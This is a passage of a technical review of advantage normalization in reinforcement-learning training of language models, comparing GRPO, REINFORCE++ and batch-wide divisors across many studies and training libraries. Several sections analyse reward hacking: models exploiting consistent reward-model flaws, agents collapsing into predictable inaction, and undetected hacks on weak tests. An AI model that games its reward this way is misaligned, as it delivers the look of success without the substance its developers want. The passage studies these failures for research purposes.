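REINFORCE++-baseline divides every advantage by 3.01, which comes almost entirely from the writing scores. Writing still has ten times the influence of math, just as it does with no division. Plain REINFORCE++ is worse in this batch because the batch mean is 1.72, so even a correct math answer is below average and gets a negative advantage.

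Batch scaling preserves the ratio between reward scales, as maximizing the mean reward requires when a good piece of writing earns ten points and a correct answer earns one. This makes sense if the developer chose the scales to express priorities. Often, though, a scale is just a convention of the scoring program, and there is no reason to preserve the ratio.

GRPO removes the difference in reward scale between tasks but adds its usual difficulty bias. A separate divisor for each task removes the difference without adding that bias. *OneThinker* (2025), which trains one model on many image and video tasks, argues that per-prompt scaling distorts the balance within a task, while removing that scaling lets tasks with sparse rewards, such as math, outweigh tasks whose rewards vary over a small range. *OneThinker* therefore divides by a moving average of each task's standard deviation. *AgentRL*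 (2025) normalizes the advantages of each task's tokens separately within every batch.

In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the average size of the advantages differs between tasks. Their dataset for reading long documents has nine kinds of task, each with its own reward, such as exact match, ranking quality or word overlap with a reference summary. The spread across tasks, as a fraction of the mean, was 0.54 with mean-only advantages, 0.34 with per-prompt scaling and 0.18 with a divisor for each task. The last figure is low largely because that divisor is designed to equalize the tasks. The per-prompt figure is more informative because it shows that per-prompt scaling doesn't fully equalize them, partly because a task with many groups in which every response gets the same reward still has smaller advantages on average.

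Lv and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its average score on six benchmarks rose slightly, from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with their method. The method also gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, so the gain may not come from the divisor. The gain depended on a setting that controls how the method estimates difficulty. With two of the four values they tried, the averages were 61.3 and 61.5, below GRPO's.

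This kind of scaling can do less for rare tasks. Ranking tasks make up 0.5% of the dataset, so a batch of 128 prompts contains fewer than one on average. When a task has only one prompt in the batch, its task-level standard deviation is that prompt's own, so the method becomes per-prompt scaling. A moving average like *OneThinker*'s avoids this by carrying the estimate from step to step. Equal scales also don't guarantee equal progress. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that per-task normalization ignores how much exploration each task still needs.

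Systems of cooperating models can have a similar imbalance even on one task. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study groups of agents that share a single final reward, though each agent takes part in only some attempts. If seven of eight attempts succeed, and a repair agent acts once in a successful attempt and once in the failed one, GRPO gives that agent advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. Its average squared advantage is then 3.57 instead of 1. By their formula, 2.29 of this comes from the agent's larger reward variance and 1.29 from its lower mean. Using the agent's own mean and standard deviation would give it +1 and −1. Normalizing this way improved average results over GRPO by 5.6% on math and 15.2% on search and largely eliminated gradient spikes, though this comparison changes the mean and the divisor together.

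### Separating the mean from the divisor in retrieval training

A document-search experiment shows more clearly that the mean and the divisor can fail in different ways. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Jingming Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to add helpful terms to both search queries and documents. The reward is a ranking score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. Each query's score depends on how the model rewrote the documents. There are too many combinations of rewrites to score them all, so the researchers averaged over random samples, which left a little noise in the rewards.

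This setting combines two difficulties. Some queries are much easier than others, so scores differ widely between prompts. Within a group, scores often barely differ, especially for irrelevant documents, whose wording seldom affects the ranking. A made-up batch with two responses per prompt shows what each method does:

| Prompt | Rewards | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++-baseline | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
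| Easy query | 0.78, 0.82 | −1, +1 | +1.15, +1.29 | −1.22, +1.22 | −0.02, +0.02 |
| Hard query | 0.10, 0.14 | −1, +1 | −1.29, −1.15 | −1.22, +1.22 | −0.02, +0.02 |
| Irrelevant document, noise only | 0.459, 0.461 | −1, +1 | −0.004, +0.004 | −0.06, +0.06 | −0.001, +0.001 |

Plain REINFORCE++ fails because it subtracts the mean of the whole batch, which reinforces both rewrites of the easy query and discourages both rewrites of the hard one. These effects cancel on average over many samples, but between-prompt variance makes up 99.7% of the total here, so the noise is much larger than the useful signal. GRPO fails because it divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, which gives noise of 0.002 in the ranking score as much weight as a real improvement of 0.04.

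Jingming Liu and colleagues found both patterns in their data. With batch normalization, the advantages all had the same sign in 63.9% of groups with a keyword search engine and in 84.4% with one that compares meanings. With GRPO, about 94% of groups started with a very small spread of rewards, which dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarged.

Training with plain REINFORCE++ had almost no effect on keyword search. The untrained model scored 0.363 on a set of medical documents, and REINFORCE++ raised this to at most 0.366. With the other search engine, REINFORCE++ did worse than the untrained model. The researchers' own method, which subtracts the group mean without dividing, reached 0.403 on keyword search, while no alternative exceeded 0.376.

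However, their method also multiplies the advantages by 1 for queries, 0.2 for relevant documents and 0.1 for irrelevant ones, because irrelevant documents make up most of each batch. Without these weights, group centring also did no better than 0.376, so at least two-thirds of the improvement over the untrained model depended on them. If the GRPO and REINFORCE++ runs lacked the same weights, the comparison understates how well those methods could do.

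The study's evidence against REINFORCE++ also doesn't apply to REINFORCE++-baseline, which the researchers did not test. In the made-up batch, REINFORCE++-baseline compares each rewrite with others of the same text and keeps the noise small relative to the real differences. Its advantages are proportional to the mean-only ones, so with the same hand-set weights it should perform about as well, apart from the effect of larger steps.

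## Tests of the reward-hacking claim

Hu and colleagues inferred reward hacking from chat runs in which GRPO gained reward faster than REINFORCE++ but also moved further from the starting model. Larger update steps could also produce these curves. A better test would compare two runs that differ only in the divisor used to scale advantages, with a measure of quality not used in training. If per-prompt scaling causes hacking, the training reward should rise in both runs, but the independent measure should fall only in the run with per-prompt scaling.

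In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) define a reward as hackable if maximizing it can leave the model worse, by the true standard, than before training. A model that improves less than it could have does not count as hacked. The distinction matters because dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm that isn't reward hacking.

### When per-prompt scaling amplifies errors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the score that a learned reward model gives to response i as

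r_i = f_i + ε_i

where f_i is the response's real quality and ε_i is the reward model's error, with variance τ². If the error is unrelated to quality, the scores in a large group have a variance of about Var(f) + τ², and GRPO's advantage is

(r_i − r̄)/√(Var(f) + τ²)

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1, of which a share τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) is error. The division doesn't change this share within a prompt, because it scales quality and error equally. But it gives prompts where the variance is mostly error as much weight as prompts where it is mostly quality.

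Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on both prompt A and prompt B. Real quality has a standard deviation of 1 on prompt A and 0.1 on prompt B.

| | Mean-only or batch scaling | Per-prompt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A's share of the squared advantages | 95% | 50% |
| Prompt B's share | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the total that is error | 7% | 42% |

Li and colleagues conclude that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. The derivation supports only the second claim, since nothing in it would make the division useful.

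Amplified reward-model errors can lead to reward hacking if they are consistent. Random errors would cancel over many steps and only slow training down, but a reward model makes the same errors repeatedly. Suppose it gives every answer with bullet points an extra 0.05. On a prompt where the answers are otherwise equally good and half of them use bullet points, GRPO gives the bulleted answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On a prompt where real quality varies by several points, the same 0.05 hardly affects the advantages. Per-prompt scaling could therefore teach a model to exploit a small, consistent flaw much faster than training that only subtracts the mean.

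### A chat ablation

Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. A learned reward model scored the quality of each response. In some runs, they multiplied this score by how much the response differed from the rest of its group, measured by word sequences or by meaning. For each reward, they trained one model with advantages divided by the group's standard deviation and one without that division.

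GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The last column gives the number of distinct answers among ten responses to the same open-ended prompt.

| Reward | Divisor | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality | group | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
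| Quality | none | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | group | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | none | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | group | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | none | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the divisor improved scores in eight of the nine comparisons. With the plain quality reward, the Arena-Hard score rose by seven points, but the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, and they account only for the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. Still, the results are consistent across three rewards, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

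These results don't meet the strict definition of hacking. With the divisor, the win rate on AlpacaEval, an independent measure, still rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, though by less than without it. Diversity collapsed, but removing the divisor restored only 0.2 of the 3.2 distinct answers lost by training on quality. The larger recovery in the last row is not independent evidence, because the classifier that rewarded different meanings was trained on the same human annotations that the benchmark uses.

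Step size could also contribute. The runs included a small KL penalty in the loss, and removing the divisor changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Li and colleagues did not compare the models at equal KL divergence.

On math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, they found that the choice of divisor made little difference, which they attribute to the absence of noise in the rewards. Group size could also explain this. If two groups of eight responses each contain both correct and incorrect answers, dividing by each group's standard deviation changes their relative weight by at most a factor of about 1.5, whether or not the rewards are noisy.

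### Agents that learned to be predictable

The most severe damage occurred in an experiment with agents. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent got 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the agent could earn at most 0.1 points from prediction, or 1% of the reward for completing the task.

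The problem is in groups where every attempt fails. If C is the task reward that all the attempts share, s_i the total change in attempt i's prediction accuracy and λ the coefficient of 0.1, the attempt's reward is C + λs_i. Subtracting the group mean removes C, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ:

(λs_i − λs̄)/(λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄)/σ_s

The added reward is the only thing that differs between the attempts, so it determines the whole advantage, no matter how small its coefficient. (Wang's full formula includes a penalty for invalid actions, which this version leaves out.)

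A made-up batch with two groups of four attempts shows the effect. In one group, all four attempts fail and receive rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 from prediction. In the other, one attempt succeeds and receives a reward of 10, and the other three receive 0.

| Method | Four failures | Success | Failures beside the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Mean-only | −0.04, −0.02, 0, +0.06 | +7.50 | −2.50 |
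| REINFORCE++-baseline | −0.01, −0.01, 0, +0.02 | +2.45 | −0.82 |
| REINFORCE++ | −0.38, −0.38, −0.37, −0.35 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

GRPO reinforces the most predictable failure almost as strongly as the success. The effect was larger in Wang's code because the code computed each group's statistics over all the steps of the group's four episodes, up to 200 values. Advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9 in groups where all four episodes failed.

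Success on ALFWorld rose to 34% by step 25 and then fell to zero by step 85, while prediction accuracy reached 100%. A smaller model that collapsed in the same way visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for one that did not collapse, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Staying put makes the next observation easy to predict, but it also makes success rarer, which produces more all-failed groups and further reinforces the behavior.

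Wang trained agents with and without the prediction reward under several advantage formulas. The table shows average success over the last six validation rounds. Each cell comes from one training run.

| Method | Without prediction reward | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Mean-only | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| RLOO | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 55.2% | 48.4% |

Removing only the divisor prevented the collapse, whereas cutting the coefficient to a tenth did not, as expected from the algebra. The result also held on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the success rate under GRPO was 60.4% without the prediction reward, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with it but without the divisor. The gaps between collapsed and healthy runs are far larger than the variation among healthy runs, so relying on single runs is less of a concern here than in the chat ablation.

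In another run, Wang separated noise from exploitable error by replacing the prediction score with random values of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success dropped to 23.4% but never reached zero. Amplified noise was enough to do serious damage, but complete collapse required a signal that the agent could learn to control.

A collapsed agent earned at most 0.1 points per episode, while an agent that succeeded half the time earned about 5. Total reward therefore fell along with task success, so this was not ordinary reward hacking. GRPO had stopped maximizing the reward it was given. A reward that better measured what the designer wanted would not necessarily fix this, since the original reward already gave far more points for success than for prediction.

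Enlarging a small reward can also help, provided that reward is worth optimizing. In the tool-calling experiment by Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues, the model failed to learn the required format without the divisor.

Wang's result also limits the argument by Ge and colleagues that low reward variance makes longer steps safe. Ge and colleagues' analysis covers 0/1 rewards, where a group of failures has no variance and produces no step. Adding even a tiny second reward gives that group a full-sized step in a direction unrelated to success.

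### Image generation

He and colleagues come closest to the test described at the start. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with 24 images per prompt. In one experiment, the reward was how accurately the images displayed the requested text. They also scored the images on measures not used in training, including three models that predict human preferences (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3).

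| Training | Text accuracy (trained) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Without the divisor | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Without the divisor, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

GRPO's model meets the strict definition of hacking, since the trained score rose while every independent measure fell below its starting value. Without the divisor, the trained score was almost the same and the independent measures fell by 13% to 53% less. All of them still ended below their starting values, so removing the divisor reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty reduced it more, bringing every measure except diversity above its starting value, but lowered text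 accuracy by 0.06.

A second experiment rewarded images for containing the right objects in the right arrangement. On some measures, removing the divisor helped less than it had in the first experiment. HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 with the divisor and to 6.91 without it.

He and colleagues blame the nearly equal scores of similar images. That explanation fits the model of signal and noise, but smaller steps could again produce the same pattern. Equal text accuracy doesn't rule this out, because both runs scored close to the maximum of 1. A model can keep drifting after its score has levelled off, and the run with larger steps would drift further. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence would help here too.

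### Overconfident forecasts

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec derived the bias behind the earlier forecasting example, in which per-prompt scaling pushed a model toward overconfidence. The reward is again the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Let p be the true probability of an event and q the model's forecast. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the corresponding average rewards. GRPO's average advantage for the forecast q is approximately

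p · (log q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (log(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this is the true advantage. σ₁ and σ₀ are equal only when the forecasts are spread evenly around 50%. If the forecasts cluster at high values, log(1 − q) varies much more than log q, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. GRPO therefore shrinks the penalty for misplaced confidence relative to the reward for justified confidence. The forecasts then become more extreme, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ and strengthens the bias.

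Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities, using a minimal model that chose a forecast between 1% and 99%. GRPO drove the forecasts to one extreme or the other. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happens.

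| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the divisor | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the divisor. Step size can't explain the result, because GRPO converged to the wrong forecasts in the simulation and smaller steps would only have delayed this. Reusing old samples didn't cause the error either, since the simulated results were nearly identical with one update per batch and with ten.

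As in Wang's experiment, the model did not exploit a flaw in the reward. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, always forecasting 99% earns an average reward of −0.93, while forecasting 80% earns −0.50. GRPO moved the model toward 99%, the forecast with the lower reward. These two studies give the clearest evidence that per-prompt scaling can ruin a model, but they demonstrate a distorted objective rather than overoptimization of a flawed reward.

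### Lost diversity can come from the group mean

Subtracting the group mean can reduce diversity, a loss that researchers often treat as a symptom of reward hacking. The subtraction weakens some rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. If a group has two responses and they differ, both get the same bonus, and the subtraction cancels it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that such a bonus keeps only a third of its intended weight with four responses and three-sevenths with eight.

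The experiments in that paper confirm that diversity can collapse even when advantages are not divided by anything. A nine-billion-parameter model was trained on two responses per prompt, with a reward for both quality and difference. The number of distinct answers in ten fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04.

Another experiment trained the model to reproduce the spread of opinions in public surveys. The squared error was 0.197 before training. With two responses per question, it rose to 0.491 under mean-only advantages and 0.508 with the divisor added. With four responses, the errors were 0.181 and 0.207. The divisor made little difference in either case.

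REINFORCE++-baseline subtracts the group mean, so it would have the same problem as GRPO. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean, which barely depends on the other responses to the same prompt, so it should keep about half the weight of the bonus at any group size. The paper did not test plain REINFORCE++, but REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group reduced the survey error to 0.131. This is an argument for subtracting the batch mean, but not for dividing by the batch standard deviation.

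### Evidence for batch scaling itself

Most of these experiments compare per-prompt scaling with no scaling, and direct tests of batch scaling are rare. For chat with a learned reward model, the closest to a direct test is still Hu and colleagues' own 2025 comparison, in which REINFORCE++-baseline scored 2.6 points below GRPO on Arena-Hard. Recent work with detailed rubrics has not added such a test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tested only removing the divisor and reported the training reward, which would also rise if the model were hacking it.

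Wang's REINFORCE++ run did not collapse, and by the end only 37.5% of its groups consisted entirely of failures. Its success rate was 6.8 points lower with the prediction reward than without it, which is within the noise for single runs. But plain REINFORCE++ changes the mean as well as the divisor, so the run does not show that batch scaling is better than leaving out the divisor.

In theory, REINFORCE++-baseline should share most of the benefits of removing the per-prompt divisor, including when programs cheat on weak tests, because its advantages are proportional to the mean-only ones. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that under per-prompt scaling, an undetected hack gets its largest advantage when few other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, a lone hack gets 3.9 times the advantage of a hack that is one of eight passing responses. Mean-only and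 batch scaling still favor the lone hack, but they reduce the ratio to 1.9.

The protection depends on the batch including some prompts with large, meaningful reward differences. Wang's batches contained 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all 32 would fail in 19% of batches. If the chance were 1%, all would fail in 72%. The prediction reward would again be the main source of variance in such a batch, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation would enlarge it much as GRPO's scaling does. Chat training could reach a similar state gradually, as the responses to every prompt become more alike and the reward model's errors make up more of the remaining variance. Subtracting only the mean would let the advantages shrink as this happened, while also dividing by the batch's standard deviation would keep them at full size.

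## What released training recipes and software use

The experiments don't settle which divisor is best, and published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ. Some divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, some by the batch's, and some don't divide at all. Some teams chose after a comparison, while others kept an existing setting or gave an unsound reason.

### Recipes with a batch-wide divisor

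Mistral trained its Magistral models with a version of batch scaling, described in *Magistral*. The trainer subtracts the group mean from each reward, discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and divides the remaining advantages by their standard deviation within a minibatch. Mistral chose this method after an ablation found no significant difference between the options it tested. In the final training runs, each minibatch was a whole batch, which shrank in stages from about 8,000 responses to 2,000, so the standard deviation always came from a large sample.

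Mistral's filter removes groups whose rewards are all equal, so a group of entirely wrong answers can still pass if their rewards differ. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1 and a badly formatted one earns 0, so a group with seven well-formatted wrong answers and one badly formatted one passes. Per-prompt scaling would give that formatting error the same negative advantage as a lone wrong answer among seven correct ones. With Mistral's batch-wide divisor, the lone wrong answer's advantage is nine times as large in magnitude as the formatting error's.

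Khatri and colleagues also use batch scaling in ScaleRL, because they consider it theoretically sound and found it marginally better in their shorter runs.

*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a different reason for normalizing across the batch. It samples more responses for some prompts than for others, and it normalizes this way "to prevent large groups from dominating gradient scale". Batch scaling can't prevent that, because it divides every advantage by the same number. The loss averages over all responses in the batch, so larger groups have more weight. If group size doesn't depend on the rewards, a group of k responses contributes k − 1 times the gradient of its prompt's expected reward, so a group of eight has seven times the weight of a group of two, with or without batch scaling. Using a leave-one-out baseline and averaging within each group before averaging across groups would remove the imbalance.

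### Recipes without a divisor

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* subtracts the group mean from each reward and multiplies the difference by 6. To explain the choice, it compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would give the best response in either group an advantage of +1.22. Multiplying by 6 instead gives +3 in the first group and +0.3 in the second.

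Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by one-sixth, so this recipe matches batch scaling only when the centred rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.17. If that standard deviation halves during training, batch scaling in effect raises the multiplier to 12, whereas in this recipe the multiplier stays at 6 and the advantages shrink.

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), many of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained agents to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking or typing. The formula in the main text divides by the group's standard deviation, but according to an appendix on training details, that division was turned off, so classifying the recipe by its main formula would put it in the wrong category.

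The choice matters in this system because its rewards give partial credit. One task asks the agent to fill five spreadsheet cells with formulas, and a reference to the wrong cell can lower the reward by as little as 0.06 points. If seven of eight attempts are perfect and the last has one such mistake, per-prompt scaling gives that last attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would get for leaving the whole column empty. Subtracting only the mean gives −0.05 for the small mistake and −0.88 for the empty column.

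*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* does not divide by the standard deviation in any method it compares, partly to keep the mathematics tractable. With more than two responses per prompt, the division adds a distortion that rises and falls with group size and has no simple formula. The paper calculates numerically where training should settle when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the probability of the best answer there by up to 0.19, and trained nine-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

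### Recipes that keep GRPO's divisor

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with per-prompt advantage scaling. DAPO kept this scaling but changed the clipping, loss averaging and prompt selection.

*ReSPO* (2026), which studies training on responses from older versions of the model, also uses per-prompt scaling. The paper uses the same training configuration for its own method and every baseline. This is sensible, since changing the divisor would make the new method's effect harder to see. But it also means that per-prompt scaling can appear in many papers that never test it.

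### Defaults in training software

Most teams compute advantages with a library that has a default formula and a few alternatives. The table shows the advantage calculation each library documents for GRPO.

| Library | Divisor for GRPO | Documented alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | group, by default | batch, none |
| ms-swift (ModelScope) | group, by default | batch, none |
| verl | group, by default | none |
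| NeMo RL (NVIDIA) | group, if normalization is on | none, or a separate REINFORCE++ estimator |
| AReaL | batch, by default | group, none |
| rLLM | group, optional | none, or a separate REINFORCE++-baseline estimator |
| OpenRLHF | group | separate estimators for both versions of REINFORCE++, Dr. GRPO and RLOO |

TRL's defaults no longer match the original GRPO. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the KL penalty is off by default and the loss averages over all tokens in the batch. The documentation cites Liu and colleagues on two problems with GRPO, dividing by response length and dividing by the group's standard deviation. TRL's default removes the division by response length but still divides by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face warns that without the standard deviation, update size depends on the raw reward scale and the makeup of the batch. It also cites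 a claim by Zihe Liu and colleagues that dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes training more robust. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* describes the same scaling setting with the same default.

According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO in verl requires turning off division by the standard deviation, turning off the KL penalty and changing how the loss is averaged. Making only the first change matches neither published algorithm, but it tests the effect of dividing by the standard deviation better than making all three.

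Unlike the other libraries, AReaL uses batch scaling by default. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, write that the team has long used it for work ranging from the game StarCraft to language models. They acknowledge that removing the division might improve performance but keep it for "backward compatibility".

Hu and colleagues released their REINFORCE++ code in OpenRLHF. The OpenRLHF option names used here come from *Algorithm Comparison*, an unofficial guide that gets the full names of GRPO and RLOO wrong.

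### One name, several calculations

Two runs with the same algorithm name can compute advantages differently. AReaL's settings for "GRPO" subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation, which on their own amount to plain REINFORCE++. Zeng and colleagues say these settings reflect the original GRPO, but the formula they print uses group statistics. AReaL also has a separate, earlier normalization step for rewards, so a reader needs both settings to tell which method a run used. If the reward step uses group statistics, each prompt's rewards are already scaled separately, and the later batch step barely changes how prompts compare.

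#### Raw or centred rewards

The ms-swift documentation describes two ways to compute the batch standard deviation. GRPO with batch scaling uses raw rewards, while REINFORCE++ uses centred rewards. In the earlier four-prompt batch, using raw rewards makes every advantage 29% smaller than using centred ones.

The relative weight of prompts within a step stays the same, but the difference in step size can still affect a comparison.

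#### The rest of REINFORCE++

The libraries also differ on other parts of REINFORCE++. The ms-swift recipe for REINFORCE++-baseline subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas Hu and colleagues put it in the loss for that variant. The RLinf documentation describes REINFORCE++ as avoiding PPO's clipping, which Hu and colleagues keep. It also gives two different formulas for the KL penalty.

RLinf's example settings make it easy to compare the plain and baseline versions fairly, because both train on 8,192 responses per step. The plain version uses 8,192 prompts with one response each, and the baseline version uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each.

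#### Tokens or responses

Averaging is used to compute both the normalization statistics and the loss. For the statistics, Mistral computes the mean and standard deviation over responses, while RLinf's formula computes them over tokens, as Hu and colleagues do.

NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* gives an example with one response of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. If every token has the same loss, the long response has 99% of the influence when the loss is averaged over all tokens, but 50% when it is averaged within each response first. This difference is far larger than any that the choice of advantage divisor makes between two prompts in groups of eight. A comparison of GRPO with REINFORCE++ that also changes the averaging could therefore mostly measure the effect of the averaging.

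Agent training adds another unit to average over, because one episode can produce several training samples. Wang, Lu and colleagues cut each long episode into overlapping samples, one for about every ten turns, and give every sample the episode's full reward. Suppose half the episodes succeed after 30 turns and half fail after 100. Each success then produces about three samples and each failure about ten, so averaging over samples would give a success rate of 23%, compared with 50% when averaging over episodes.

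#### Minibatch or full batch

Dividing by a minibatch's standard deviation lies between batch scaling and per-prompt scaling. With one prompt per minibatch, the method would be GRPO. Suppose the four-prompt batch from earlier is split into two minibatches, A with B and C with D. The model fails once in eight attempts on A and succeeds once in eight on C. With the full batch, that failure gets an advantage of −2.56 and that success gets +2.56. After the split, the divisors are 0.424 for the first minibatch and 0.234 for the second, so the failure on A gets −2.06 and the success on C gets +3.74, only because C shares its minibatch with D, a solved prompt.

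These differences mostly disappear in large, shuffled minibatches. They matter more when a small minibatch holds only a few groups, or when the trainer sorts prompts by task or difficulty.

#### Filtering

Filtering out prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong raises the divisor used in batch-wide normalization. Libraries differ in whether they replace the removed prompts. AReaL by default keeps sampling until it has a full batch of accepted groups, while some DAPO implementations filter a fixed set of samples and train on the rest. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a filter that saves accepted prompts until there are enough for a full batch.

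A filter written for one reward scale can fail on another. The example in AReaL's documentation accepts a group if its mean reward is between 0 and 1. With rewards of −1 and 1, the same code would discard every group in which half or fewer of the responses are correct.

#### Limits and penalties after scaling

NVIDIA's guide warns that advantages can become very large when a prompt's rewards have a small standard deviation, and it offers optional clipping, with −5 and 5 as example bounds. In ordinary GRPO, these bounds have no effect on groups of 26 or fewer responses, because an advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, where G is the group size. That limit no longer applies if the code leaves each response out of the mean and standard deviation used to compute its advantage. For example, if a response scores one point below the mean of the others, and their standard deviation is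 0.005, its advantage is −200 before clipping.

NeMo RL can also overwrite the advantage of an invalid tool call with a fixed negative number after normalization. With 0/1 rewards, mean-only advantages never exceed 1 in magnitude, so a value of −1 would be a harsh penalty. It would be mild compared with a GRPO advantage of −2.65. Switching the divisor without adjusting the fixed number changes how much the model learns from its tool-call errors.

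### What adoption can show

Two releases show that strong models can be trained without GRPO's per-prompt scaling. Magistral Medium, trained with a batch-wide divisor, improved from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024. The larger agent in *CUA-GYM*, trained without a divisor, improved from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use.

These two reports can't show which option is better, because each recipe included other changes and the two scores come from different tests. Mistral also removed the KL penalty, changed how the loss was averaged, raised the upper clipping limit and selected its problems carefully. Wang, Lu and colleagues built a new set of tasks and first trained on successful examples from another model. Neither report says how the final model would have turned out with a different divisor.

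The number of projects using a normalization method is weak evidence that it works better. TRL, Unsloth and ms-swift share a default, so a thousand projects that use them may reflect one early decision to follow *DeepSeekMath*. Published recipes are also a selected sample, because teams seldom write up runs that collapsed. A divisor that failed one time in five and worked well otherwise would look safe to someone who saw only the released models.

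Mistral and Khatri and colleagues both tried the alternatives before adopting batch scaling, which makes their choices better evidence than those of teams that didn't. But they found little or no difference, so their choices support batch scaling less than it would seem from the recipes alone.
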